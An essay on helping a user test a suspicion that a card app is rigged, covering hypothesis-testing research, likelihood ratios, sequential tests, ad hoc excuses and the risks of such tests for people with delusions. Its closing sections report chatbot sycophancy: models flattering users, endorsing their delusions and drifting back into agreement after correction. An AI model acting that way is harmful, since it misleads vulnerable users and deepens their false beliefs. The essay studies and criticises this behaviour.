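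Psychologists took this as evidence of a bias towards confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the habit is often sensible. They called it the positive test strategy, in which people check cases where they expect their belief to hold. This can expose a guess that is too broad, because some of the cases that fit the guess will get a no. But "numbers going up by two" is narrower than Wason's real rule, so every set that fits the guess also fits the rule, and the answer is always yes.

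A card player who believes the app cheats only after they decline a purchase could fall into Wason's trap. If they record only the ties that follow a declined offer, they will see the predicted losses even if the app cheats on every tie. To learn whether the offers matter, they also have to record ties that don't follow an offer. Counting wins across all ties is enough to test the simpler claim that they win 30% of them, because the count would probably disprove it if the app were fair. Klayman and Ha recommend choosing the cases most likely to show that a belief is false, and these may well be cases where the believer expects to be right.

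They also warn about questions that would get the same answer whether or not the suspicion is true. In some experiments, people who wanted to find out whether someone was an extrovert asked what that person would do to liven up a party, which introverts can answer too. Similarly, the answer to "Will you lose some important ties this week?" could be yes with or without manipulation.

Just telling people to look for counterevidence may not help. In *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses on a More Difficult Version of Wason's 2–4–6 Task*, people given that instruction tried more sets that conflicted with their ideas, but they did not solve a harder version of the puzzle significantly more often than others. Comparing two possibilities seems to work better. *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task* (Ball and Gale, 2006) reports that success rises from about 20% to over 60% when people look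 for two complementary rules, one for the sets that fit and one for the rest.

*Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports a similar improvement from a short training exercise. Sixty people learned to list the features of the example, write down the opposite of each, and use the opposites in their tests. Of these, 78% found the rule, compared with 37% of people without training and 38% of those who only listed the features. Thinking of "descending" as the opposite of "ascending" led people to try sets such as 6, 4, 2, which drew their attention to the feature that mattered.

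This suggests asking the card player both what the next fifty ties will look like if the app is rigged and what they will look like if it's fair. People solving number puzzles have no grievance, though, so an angry player may benefit less from the comparison.

The AI can choose poor tests as well. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave puzzles like Wason's to eleven LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that they too preferred sets that fitted their current guess. The models' average success rate rose from 42% to 56% with prompts adapted from studies of people. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), twelve LLMs played a version with categories of words, and those that tested examples that didn't fit their own guesses did much better. The best, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the games. Newer models may do better, but an AI that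 doubts the player's suspicion should always check that its proposed test could come out in the player's favour.

### Fifty flips

Suppose the player is more convinced than in the earlier calculations and puts the probability of rigging at 80%, while the AI puts it at 2%. The player claims a 30% win rate, and they agree on 50 flips. A fair app will give the player 25 wins on average, and the app they suspect will give them 15, but either result could easily be a few wins higher or lower. If each flip has a probability p of being a win, the chance of exactly k wins in n flips is:

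C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k wins and n − k losses can occur. If the player and the AI count 18 or fewer wins as support for rigging, adding up the chances of 0 to 18 wins gives a 3.25% chance of a false positive when the app is fair and an 86% chance of detecting rigging when the win rate is 30%. A cutoff of 19 would raise the chance of detection to 92% but nearly double the chance of a false positive, to 5.9%.

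A false-positive chance of 3.25% does not mean that a player who wins 18 or fewer can be almost 97% sure of cheating. Suppose 20 of 1,000 apps are rigged. On average, the test would pick out 17 of those, but also 32 of the 980 fair ones, so nearly two thirds of the apps that looked rigged would be fair.

The exact number of wins tells them more than which side of the cutoff it falls on. As before, each win multiplies the odds of rigging by 0.6 and each loss multiplies them by 1.4. With 24 wins and 26 losses, the likelihood ratio is:

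0.6^24 × 1.4^26 = 0.030

This result favours fairness by about 33:1. The player's odds in favour of rigging fall from 4:1 to about 4:33, a probability of 11%. If the player wins only 16, the evidence favours rigging by about 26:1, and the AI's odds in favour of rigging rise from 1:49 to about 26:49, a probability of 35%.

| Wins in 50 flips | What the result favours | Player's probability of rigging (80% before) | AI's probability of rigging (2% before) |
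|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Rigging, 26 to 1 | 99% | 35% |
| 18 | Rigging, 4.8 to 1 | 95% | 9% |
| 20 | Fairness, 1.1 to 1 | 78% | 1.8% |
| 22 | Fairness, 6.2 to 1 | 39% | 0.3% |
| 24 | Fairness, 33 to 1 | 11% | 0.06% |

Both 16 and 18 wins fall below the cutoff, but 16 is more than five times as strong as evidence of rigging. Before the test, the player should promise to accept that the app is probably fair after 22 or more wins, which a fair app has an 84% chance of producing. The AI should promise to accept that the app is probably rigged only after 15 or fewer wins, which an app with a 30% win rate has just a 57% chance of producing.

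The AI should tell the player this before they start. Otherwise, a player who wins 17 ties will feel, with some reason, that the AI changed the standard after seeing the result. Between 16 and 21 wins, they will still disagree about whether the app is probably rigged, and neither will be reasoning badly. They can record more flips and keep multiplying from where they left off.

### When the suspected bias is small

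Fifty ties, like forty, are too few to detect a small bias reliably. Twenty-four wins in fifty are only 1.05 times as likely if the flips are fair as they are if the true win rate is 45%. The table shows how many more flips the test needs.

| Flips | Wins that count as support for rigging | False positives | Chance of detecting a 30% win rate | Chance of detecting a 45% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
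| 20 | 5 or fewer | 2.07% | 42% | 6% |
| 50 | 18 or fewer | 3.25% | 86% | 13% |
| 100 | 40 or fewer | 2.84% | 99% | 18% |
| 850 | 397 or fewer | 2.96% | Over 99.9% | 85% |

The number of flips needed grows roughly with the square of the precision required. A 45% win rate is 5 percentage points below fair, a quarter of the 20-point gap for a 30% rate, so detecting it takes about sixteen times as many flips. At twenty ties a session, the player would need 43 sessions instead of three.

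Few people will keep careful records for that long. An AI should tell the player this when they name a figure like 45%, rather than propose fifty flips that would probably miss the bias. Pooling records from many players would be more practical. The player may also decide the test isn't worth the trouble, since a 45% win rate would mean only one extra loss in every twenty ties.

The player should choose the win rate to test, because it is their suspicion. If the AI suggested 30% to a player who had 40% in mind, the test could easily miss what they suspected. An app with a 40% win rate would give 18 or fewer wins in fifty only about a third of the time. If the player can't decide, the AI might ask what win rate would make them feel cheated and test that.

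### Stopping early

The error rates in the table apply only if the player waits until the fiftieth flip to judge the suspicion. A player who is losing badly may want to declare it confirmed earlier, as soon as the win rate is 36% or less, the rate for eighteen wins in fifty. That rate is weaker evidence after only ten flips, when it means three or fewer wins, which a fair app produces 17% of the time. Each further check increases the chance of a false positive.

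In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), the statistician Glenn Shafer proposes a method he calls testing by betting. Someone who doubts a claim about probabilities bets against it at the odds it implies. The more they multiply their money, the stronger the evidence against the claim. Play money works as well as real money, but they must declare each bet before seeing the outcome.

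Suppose the card player starts with one imaginary point. Before every flip, they bet 40% of their points, at even odds, that they will lose the tie. Their points are multiplied by 1.4 if they lose it and by 0.6 if they win it. These are the same factors as before, so the player's points always equal the likelihood ratio. On a fair app the bets give no advantage, because 1.4 and 0.6 average to 1.

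On a fair app, the chance of ever reaching 20 points is at most 1 in 20, however long the player continues. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) states the general result, known as Ville's inequality. Suppose 100 players of a fair app start with one point each and stop if they reach 20. Fair bets don't change the total on average, so the group should still have about 100 points. If six players typically reached 20, they alone would have 120, and the other players couldn't offset the excess because nobody can have fewer than zero.

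So the player can check the score after every flip and stop as soon as it reaches 20. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) likewise lets researchers reject a hypothesis the first time the score reaches 1 divided by their chosen error rate, no matter how often they have checked.

The test also needs a way to end in the AI's favour. They can agree to stop if the score falls to one twentieth of a point. If the app really has a 30% win rate, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. With both stopping points, this is the sequential probability ratio test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that a betting test without the lower stopping point is Wald's test with no way of accepting the original hypothesis. Six straight wins would end the card test in favour of fairness, and nine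 straight losses in favour of rigging. The test would typically take about 35 flips, but sometimes many more than 50.

The cap on false positives holds even if the player guesses the size of the bias wrongly, because it depends only on how fair flips behave. But a wrong guess makes real rigging harder to detect. If the true win rate is 40%, a player who bets as though it were 30% will typically have about as many points after fifty flips as at the start. Shafer warns that a low score may only mean the bettor should try a different bet, so a player who runs out of points has good evidence against a 30% win rate but not against every kind of cheating.

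Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, replied to Shafer that before researchers adopt the method, they need real examples in which the choice of score has a clear justification and the assumptions about the data are uncertain. The card test's score is justified because it comes from the player's own prediction. Its assumptions are easier to challenge, because the 30% figure treats every flip alike. An app might rig only the ties in close matches, and averaging these with fair ties would dilute the evidence.

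*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reforms, adds that early stopping can undermine some likelihood-based tests, although many people believe that all of them are immune. The card test is immune because both claims, 30% and 50%, are exact numbers.

AI systems have already used a similar procedure in science. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), one LLM agent takes a claim, such as that a certain gene regulates an immune protein, and designs experiments to test different parts of it. The system combines the results one after another while controlling the chance of a false positive. The arithmetic for the card app is much simpler, and an AI can do it after each flip.

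### What can spoil the record

The most likely problem is that the player leaves out some wins. They are more likely to remember to write down an annoying loss than a win in a match they were already winning. If a player on a fair app records every loss but forgets one win in five, wins will make up 44% of the record, and the chance of a false positive in fifty recorded flips will rise from 3.25% to about 14%. If they forget every other win, the chance is about 70%.

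Wason gave his students a sheet to record every set they tried, their reason and the answer, so that he didn't have to rely on memory. The player needs a similar record, with a numbered line for each tie. If the app keeps a match history, they can check their notes against it for missing ties. A screen recording is better still, because it captures ties that the player would have overlooked.

To save time, a player might ask the AI to flip the coin fifty times instead. Those flips would reveal nothing about the app, and they might not even resemble fair flips. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 LLMs on drawing random numbers from 15 kinds of probability distribution. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the models failed on all 15. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang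 and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on choosing at random between equivalent options, with their reasoning switched off. In the worst case, a model gave the same answer 97% of the time, when chance would give 25%.

An AI that can run code can easily fix this by using an ordinary random number generator. If it simulates flips to show the player how streaky a fair coin can be, it must label them as a demonstration and keep them out of the record.

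The player may come back a week later in a new conversation, where the AI has no access to the prediction, so a dated note or spreadsheet outside the chat is safer. The AI should ask for that record instead of reconstructing what the player probably said, since knowing the result could bias the reconstruction. If a phone breaks and ten of the fifty results are lost, the other forty still count, because the accident had nothing to do with who won. If the player deleted ten results after a bad run, the missing flips probably contained more losses than usual, and the remaining ones would make the app look fairer than it is.

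Some tests cost money. A player who thinks the app punishes people for not paying would have to pay to compare the two conditions. Klayman and Ha discuss a similar difficulty in university admissions, where a panel can see how the students it accepted are doing but would have to admit some of the others to find out whether it was right to reject them. The AI should suggest that the player keep count of the ties they win without paying. If they win about half, the suspicion has failed. If they win 30%, they have evidence of rigging but don't yet know whether payment has anything to do with it, and the AI shouldn't encourage them to spend money to find out. With some people, an AI shouldn't propose a test at all.

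### How the conversation might go

A player tells the AI that the card app is "obviously rigged" and that they lose every tie that matters. "I can't see the app's code, so I can't rule that out," the AI replies. "Do you mean that it makes you lose tie-breaking coin flips more often than chance in all matches, or only in important ones?" The player says all matches, and guesses that they win about 30% of the flips. The AI asks what they would expect from a fair app. "Half, I suppose," the player answers.

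"Then we can check," says the AI. "Could you write down the results of the next 50 ties you play, starting with the first one tonight and including the wins you don't care about? I wouldn't play extra matches or buy anything for this. You're predicting about 15 wins, and I'm predicting about 25. If you win 18 or fewer, that's evidence for your view, and at 15 or fewer I'd think the app was probably rigged. At 22 or more, would you agree that it probably isn't making you lose 70% of the time?" The player asks about the results in between. "From 19 to 21, we wouldn't have learned much, and we'd need more flips. Does that seem fair to you? If so, could you save this prediction somewhere outside our chat?"

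The player agrees and returns nine days later with 24 wins and 26 losses. The AI asks, "Did you record every tie?" The player has checked the list against the app's match history, and nothing is missing. "Then this result is about 33 times more likely on a fair app than on one where you win 30% of ties," the AI says. "It doesn't rule out a small bias, such as a 45% win rate, which would take hundreds of ties to detect. What would you say the chance of rigging is now?"

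## What if the prediction fails and the belief stays?

After 24 wins in 50, the player might answer, "Still 80%. It knew I was counting." This is an ad hoc explanation, an assumption that someone adds after a failed prediction to keep a belief intact.

Someone can always explain a failed prediction without giving up the belief, because no prediction follows from a belief alone. The player expected about 15 wins because they believed that the app gives them a 30% chance, but they also assumed that they would record every tie and that the app would treat recorded ties like any others. Twenty-four wins suggest that the belief or one of these assumptions is wrong, but the count doesn't show which.

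*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) traces the point to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who wrote that a physicist "can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all beliefs about the world. Astronomers have sometimes been right to blame an extra assumption instead of the theory, and sometimes wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and observers then found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist and the error was in Newton's theory.

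### How much belief an excuse can save

Gershman argues that it can be rational to blame the extra assumption. How much belief should survive depends on how probable the belief and the assumption were before the test:

belief after = belief before × (1 − a) / (1 − a × belief before)

Here, a is the probability the person gave the extra assumption, supposing the belief is true. Say the player was 80% sure the app was rigged and 90% sure that a rigged app would treat recorded ties normally. After a failed prediction, their belief in rigging should fall to 29%. If they had been only 50% sure that a rigged app would treat recorded ties normally, their belief should fall only to 67%.

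The formula treats the failed result as impossible if both the belief and the assumption are true. Twenty-four wins are only improbable on an app with a 30% win rate, so a full calculation for the 90% case gives slightly different figures:

| Possibility | Before the test | After 24 wins in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The app is fair | 20% | 66% |
| The app is rigged, including during tests | 72% | 7% |
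| The app is rigged but behaves during tests | 8% | 27% |

The result made the player's excuse more than three times as probable, but only because it nearly ruled out the other kind of rigging. The odds of the excuse against a fair app are still 2 to 5, because both predict about 25 wins. A player who gave the excuse an 8% probability beforehand can therefore reasonably be about 34% sure of rigging now, but not 80%.

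People rarely assign a probability to an excuse before they need it. So before the first flip, the AI should ask, "If you win about half, what could explain that besides a fair app?" and have the player write down the answer and how likely it seems. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* similarly argues that scientists who use models like Gershman's should fix their assumptions in advance, because they can adjust them afterwards to fit any result.

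Gershman acknowledges that nobody has systematically tested this account of how people reason, and that wishful thinking could explain much of the same behaviour. We can use the formula to work out what the player should believe, but not to predict what they will believe.

### An app that behaves during tests

Some beliefs include a reason to dismiss contrary evidence. Anyone clever enough to rig the flips might be clever enough to hide it, so a normal result can look like part of the deception. That suspicion isn't always absurd. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road.

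The AI can look for an equivalent of the road by asking how the app would know it was being tested. If the player thinks it detects screen recordings, they should expect to win about 30% of ties when they record the matches with pencil and paper instead. If they think it noticed the test in some other way, they should expect their win rate to have risen when the test began, which they can check in the match history.

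Suppose that, before looking at the old results, they agree to count the player's wins in the last 50 ties before the test. If the suspicion is right, there should be about 15. Old results are imperfect evidence because the suspicion arose during that period, which probably contains more losses than usual. If the player still won 25 of those ties, the result would favour a fair app by about 78 to 1 over one that cheated until the test began, and the player's remaining 34% should fall below 1%. Fifteen wins would support the player's suspicion, though less strongly than 15 wins in new flips.

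The player could reply that the company falsified the history too. Gershman describes how conspiracy theories need more and more supporting claims like this one. Holocaust deniers, for example, have to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. If they say the missing people emigrated, they have to explain why immigration statistics don't show this. If they say the statistics were falsified, they have to explain why someone would do that. Each added assumption makes the story less probable. If three assumptions are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. Gershman therefore recommends addressing the supporting assumptions one at a time instead of attacking the central belief.

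In the version of the belief that is hardest to disprove, the app somehow knows whenever the player counts ties, by any method. No count can contradict this. But it implies that players can prevent the cheating by recording every tie with pencil and paper.

### People who saw their predictions fail

Dowsers claim to find hidden water or metal by the movements of a rod or twig, and many have taken tests after agreeing to the rules. The Independent Investigations Group, a sceptics' organisation in Los Angeles, tested Lewis Rees in March 2012. He had to find a gallon of water hidden under one of 15 boxes three times in a row. The chance of doing this by guessing was 1 in 3,375. Rees first checked the floor for interference, had the organisers move some boxes, and practised on a jug whose position he knew. He then confidently chose box 3, but the water was under box 14. He also chose the wrong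 box in the next two trials.

Rees said the test was fair, and he seemed to accept that his own unconscious movements might be turning the rod. Careful preparation may have kept him from making excuses. But he had been dowsing for seven years, and after one afternoon of testing he still intended to continue and to test himself more strictly.

Other dowsers made excuses quickly. Paul Whincup described one test in a letter that the Australian Skeptics printed alongside an article by Plummer, *Skeptics Test Psychic Surgeon*. Twenty-six dowsers in Western Australia tried to find which of ten cardboard boxes held a kilo of brass, and the box with the brass was the only one nobody chose. One dowser withdrew, saying it was impossible to dowse through the glue in cardboard. As the day went on, others blamed 73 underground streams, a buried sheet of aluminium and the spectators' jewellery.

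The New England Skeptical Society's *Dowsing in Connecticut* mentions another common excuse called "remanence", the idea that dowsers detect traces of water that used to be there. Unlike most of these excuses, this one suggests an obvious next test, which is to use containers that have never held water.

The James Randi Educational Foundation's *The Matter of Dowsing* asserts that failing a test never changes a dowser's mind. James Randi, the magician who wrote it, had tested many dowsers and considered them unusually honest. But he also campaigned against paranormal claims, and he gives no count. A dowser who gave up a year later would have had little reason to tell him.

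A trip to Antarctica in December 2024 had more mixed results. Many flat-earthers think Antarctica is the rim of a disc, where the sun could not stay up for 24 hours. Will Duffy, a Denver pastor who accepts that the Earth is round, spent three years organising an expedition to settle the matter, according to ScienceAlert. Four flat-earthers and four "globers" went. IFLScience reports that Duffy promised beforehand to concede that the Earth was flat if the sun didn't stay visible for 24 hours.

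The sun stayed up, and Jeran Campanella, a well-known flat-earth YouTuber, admitted that he had been wrong about it. But he then asked, "So what does that mean?" and told viewers to find out for themselves, Nightingale reports in *'Flat-Earth' YouTuber admits 'midnight sun' exists after visit to Antarctica*. Others still believed the Earth was flat, according to ExplorersWeb's *Flat Earthers Puzzled by Observable Evidence That the Earth Is Not Flat*. FunFactz, a trivia site whose headcount for the trip contradicts the other reports, adds that Campanella now argues against the flat Earth and that former friends have attacked him for it. If that's right, seeing the sun stay up changed his mind about more than he admitted in Antarctica. Four volunteers are too few to show how common this is.

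### Does a failed prediction strengthen belief?

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes the most famous supposed case of a belief surviving a failed prediction. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, told a small group of followers that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue them. When neither came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, committed members kept their faith and tried much harder to win converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people feel, and try to reduce, when their beliefs conflict.

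*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses the researchers' newly unsealed notes to show that much of this account is false. The group had been seeking converts for months before the date, and it broke up soon afterwards. The researchers also influenced what they claimed to observe. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, and he encouraged them. When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first explanation and left the house. He then came back and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that.

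Kelly also says that Martin recanted, but that may be too strong. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically, which sounds like another ad hoc explanation. She and her closest followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, went on believing in aliens. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, for *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly should have paid more attention to how their belief in UFOs deepened. He also doubts that the study's flaws seriously weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance.

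Studies of other groups mostly don't show this pattern. Kelly cites research on Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions did not cause a surge in recruitment and sometimes reduced it. As with the backfire effect, a dramatic early report seems to have made an unusual reaction look typical.

Martin and Campanella each gave up a specific claim while keeping the wider belief, at least for a time. The card player may also accept that they don't lose 70% of ties but still think the app is unfair. That can be reasonable, because fifty coin flips provide no evidence about how the app chooses opponents or deals cards.

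### When luck confirms a false belief

The opposite can also happen, when a false belief passes its test. Each 50-flip test of a fair app has a 3.25% chance of a false positive. Over three separate tests, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.9675^3 = 9.4%

With ten tests, the chance that a fair app fails at least one is 28%. A player who keeps testing until the app fails has a good chance of eventually getting that result, even if the app is fair.

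The solution is to count all the tests together. Suppose the player wins 18, 25 and 26 ties in three tests of 50 ties each. The first result alone favours rigging by 4.8 to 1, but all 150 ties together favour fairness by about 3,000 to 1. If the player wants a separate verdict each time, they can lower the cutoff from 18 wins to 16. This reduces the chance of any false positive in three tests to 2.3%, but it also reduces each test's chance of detecting a 30% win rate from 86% to 68%.

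When many people take a test, one of them will also often score well by luck. In 2001, 52 people tried to tell bottles of water from bottles of sand at Mitta Mitta in Australia. NZ Skeptics' *Divine result pleases Australian Skeptics* (2001) reports that the best score, 14 out of 20, went to a local mother who had never tried divining before. One person guessing at random has a 5.8% chance of scoring at least 14, but among 52 guessers there is a 95% chance that at least one will. By the same logic, if 1,000 players of a fair app each recorded 50 ties, about 30 would find support for rigging, and they would probably be the ones to post their results.

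Repeating the test is the best protection against a lucky result. In the Western Australian contest, one diviner finished with a 50% success rate, and the airline TAA flew him to Sydney to try for a $40,000 prize, but he found nothing there.

### What the AI can say

If the player wins 17 ties, the AI has to accept that the result favours rigging by about 11 to 1. An AI that began at 2% should now say it puts the probability of rigging at 19%. It can suggest another 50 ties, as long as both sets count. It should be equally willing to continue when the result favours fairness, because asking for a repeat only after unwelcome results would also be making excuses.

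The AI could also blame a bad record when it gets a result it didn't expect. It should check the record for missing ties after every result, including the ones it expected.

When the player wins 24 of the 50 ties and says that the app knew about the test, the AI could answer, "It might have, and this test can't rule that out. But then you should have won only about 30% of your ties before we started. Shall we agree on which old ties to count before you look?" If the player accepts the result but still distrusts the company, there is nothing to correct, and the AI can say that the test covered only coin flips.

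Sometimes the player will reject every further check. A conviction that no evidence could change may be delusional and call for a different response, but often the player is just annoyed or tired of the subject. The AI can say, "Then I don't think counting can settle this. I still think the flips are probably fair, mainly because you won 24 of them, but I can't prove it." After that, it should drop the matter unless the player raises it again. The player can stop using the app without proving that it is rigged.

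## When should an AI not propose a test?

If the card player's test of the app turns out to be pointless, they have wasted a little time on record-keeping. Suppose another user says that her neighbours control the app and time the traffic lights to delay her, and that she has stopped leaving the house. Counting coin flips can't settle most of her claims, and proposing it could harm her.

### Suspicion or delusion?

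A persecutory delusion is a firmly held false belief that other people intend to harm the person who holds it. *A life more ordinary*, a study of patients' experiences of treatment, calls it a severe form of paranoia and links it to depression, suicidal thoughts, fear of going out and hospital admission.

Strong conviction doesn't separate the two users, though it is the most obvious sign. Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, recruited patients who were at least 60% sure of their delusion, and a card player who thinks there is an 80% chance of rigging would meet that threshold. A better sign is that the person can't imagine any result that would make them less sure.

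Three other signs are distress, how far the belief has spread, and its effect on daily life. The woman is afraid and no longer goes out, and her explanation has spread to the traffic lights, which have nothing to do with cards. The card player is annoyed but suspects only one app and still goes to work.

An AI can't diagnose either of them. It has only their messages, with no medical history or relative to consult, and some neighbours really do harass people. Psychosis is also rare enough that even a good detector would mostly raise false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, about 94% of its flags would be wrong. That share would be lower among users who say someone is persecuting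 them, but the AI still couldn't be sure about any one of them.

When several of these signs appear together, the AI should not propose a test, even if it isn't sure that the person is deluded. A test could do a deluded person a lot of harm, and an angry card player loses little by not being offered one. The AI can hold back without telling anyone that they are ill.

### How therapists test a persecutory belief

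Therapists use prediction tests, which they call behavioural experiments, with deluded patients. Suppose a man is certain that people on his street will attack him, so he goes out only after dark, with his hood up, and crosses the road when anyone approaches. These are safety behaviours, things people do to prevent the harm they fear. When nobody attacks him, he credits the hood instead of doubting his belief.

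The therapist might first help him sleep better and worry less. Then they choose a manageable situation, such as buying milk at noon, and he says what he expects to happen and how sure he is. He goes without the hood and doesn't cross the road. Afterwards, they compare what happened with his prediction and decide what to try next.

Freeman and colleagues tested their Feeling Safe Programme, which includes experiments of this kind. They randomly assigned 130 patients, nearly all on antipsychotic medication, to the programme or to befriending, in which the same psychologists offered friendly conversation, mostly about everyday topics. Over six months, average conviction fell from 87% to 49% with the programme and from 86% to 60% with befriending. After statistical adjustment, the programme's advantage was 10.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 19.8). Six months later it was 8.4 points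 and no longer statistically significant. Patients needed a high rating to enter the trial, so regression to the mean may account for part of the fall in both groups, but it can't easily explain the difference between them.

The trial doesn't show that the experiments themselves were responsible. Most patients also worked on other problems, and safety behaviours declined about equally in both groups. The programme had a clearer effect on patients' willingness to consider that they might be mistaken, which rose from 19 to 48 out of 100, compared with 20 to 37 with befriending.

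Garety, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia*, tested an eight-session therapy that used a web app and a phone app to help patients notice hasty conclusions and look for other explanations. The trial compared 181 people offered SlowMo on top of their usual care with 180 who had usual care alone. The main outcome was the score at 24 weeks on a paranoia questionnaire that runs from 32 to 160. The SlowMo group scored 5.3 points lower, which was not quite statistically significant (p = .06). The difference had been 8.1 points at 12 weeks, and ideas of persecution improved at both times, so SlowMo probably helps a little.

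Neither trial is evidence that a chatbot could do this alone. Trained psychologists with weekly supervision led the sessions in both Feeling Safe and SlowMo. Feeling Safe patients attended 19 sessions on average, and their therapists texted and phoned them between sessions. *Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions* reports that patients chose what to work on and in what order, and that therapists tracked conviction at every session. Only seven patients began with the module that contained the behavioural experiments. Most started with worry, sleep or self-confidence.

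A chatbot that proposes a test in its third message skips all of that preparation. It also can't walk to the shop with the man, see that he looks exhausted, or call his clinical team if the outing goes badly. An independent reviewer attributed none of the adverse events in the Feeling Safe trial to the treatment, but this is reassuring only for experiments done with that much support.

### Tests that do harm

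There is no known study of the harm that AI-proposed tests cause, but some of the dangers follow from how the tests work.

An AI should not propose a test that requires more gambling. A gambler who thinks an online casino is cheating could check by playing 50 more hands. At $10 a hand, in a game that pays even money and gives a 49% chance of winning, they would lose $10 on average and have about a 13% chance of losing $100 or more. Worse, the AI would have given them a reason to keep playing. A test that runs until one side wins is especially unsuitable because it has no fixed end. The AI could instead suggest looking at the betting history the casino already holds, or talk about the gambling itself, which therapists who work on gamblers' beliefs try to reduce.

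For someone who checks compulsively, a test is one more check. A person who fears that a stranger is reading their messages may already inspect their phone's settings thirty times a day. A clean result brings relief only until they wonder whether they looked properly and want to look again. The card test ends after a set number of flips, with a result that both sides accept. If a user asks to repeat a test that has already come out well, the AI should treat the request as a reason to stop testing.

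Other tests involve people who haven't agreed to take part. A man who believes that a colleague is spying on him might follow the colleague home, or accuse the colleague to see how he reacts. Either could frighten the colleague or start a fight. The accusation is also a bad test, because innocent and guilty people alike may well get angry or nervous. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, but the accuser will probably take the reaction as a confession.

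An AI should not propose a test that would be dangerous to carry out. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks. ChatGPT encouraged delusions in him, including the belief that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die. If an AI asked him what this belief predicts, he might risk his life to test it. A patient who stops taking a medicine to find out whether it is poisoned could also be in danger.

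Finally, a prediction based on a false belief can come true by chance, especially for someone who sees signs everywhere. If they watch for ten unrelated signs and each has a 10% chance of turning up on a given day, they will see at least one on about 65% of days. The card test's small risk of a false positive is tolerable when the player's likely response is to delete the app, but not when the person might flee their home or attack a neighbour. If the prediction comes true, the person can also say that the AI confirmed the belief, because it helped to design the test and promised to respect the result.

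### When the chatbot takes the user's side

A test also needs to be scored honestly, and chatbots have often done this poorly. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) identifies sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, as the main way LLMs reinforce delusions. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, which favours agreement over truth. Training a model to be warm also makes it more likely to validate false beliefs.

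*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) lists cases involving earlier psychosis or mood disorders, stimulant use, isolation and lack of sleep, but also cases in people with no psychiatric history. The AI often becomes part of the delusion. A user who believes that the chatbot is sending secret messages could read its prediction and its scoring as more secret messages.

In September 2025, *The Psychogenic Machine* reported that every model it tested tended to perpetuate delusions in 12-step simulated conversations. Newer models do much better. In August 2026, the evaluation group Transluce published results from more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users in crisis and 77 model versions released up to July 2026. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

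*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Each model received a conversation up to one of the user's messages, and another LLM graded its next reply. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing the user's delusion, 16% of the time, and one version of Grok 4.20 did so 70% of the time. The original replies, most of them by GPT-4o, did so 86% of the time, but that figure exaggerates the progress because the researchers had deliberately picked harmful conversations. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate was 50%, which is a fairer comparison with GPT-5.4.

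Models respond worse in long conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the history, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts 41% of the time, up from 30%. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) reports a small experiment with simulated users. When prompted partway through a conversation to be honest, models pushed back, then drifted into agreement again within a few turns. They could criticise the same claims correctly outside the conversation. Luthra suspects that a model's own earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction, but hasn't tested this.

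Anthropic found a similar problem in its Claude models. In simulated conversations, its 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. But when they had to continue real conversations between users and older Claude models, they changed course in only 10% (Opus 4.5) to 37% (Haiku 4.5) of cases. Anthropic hadn't selected those conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction.

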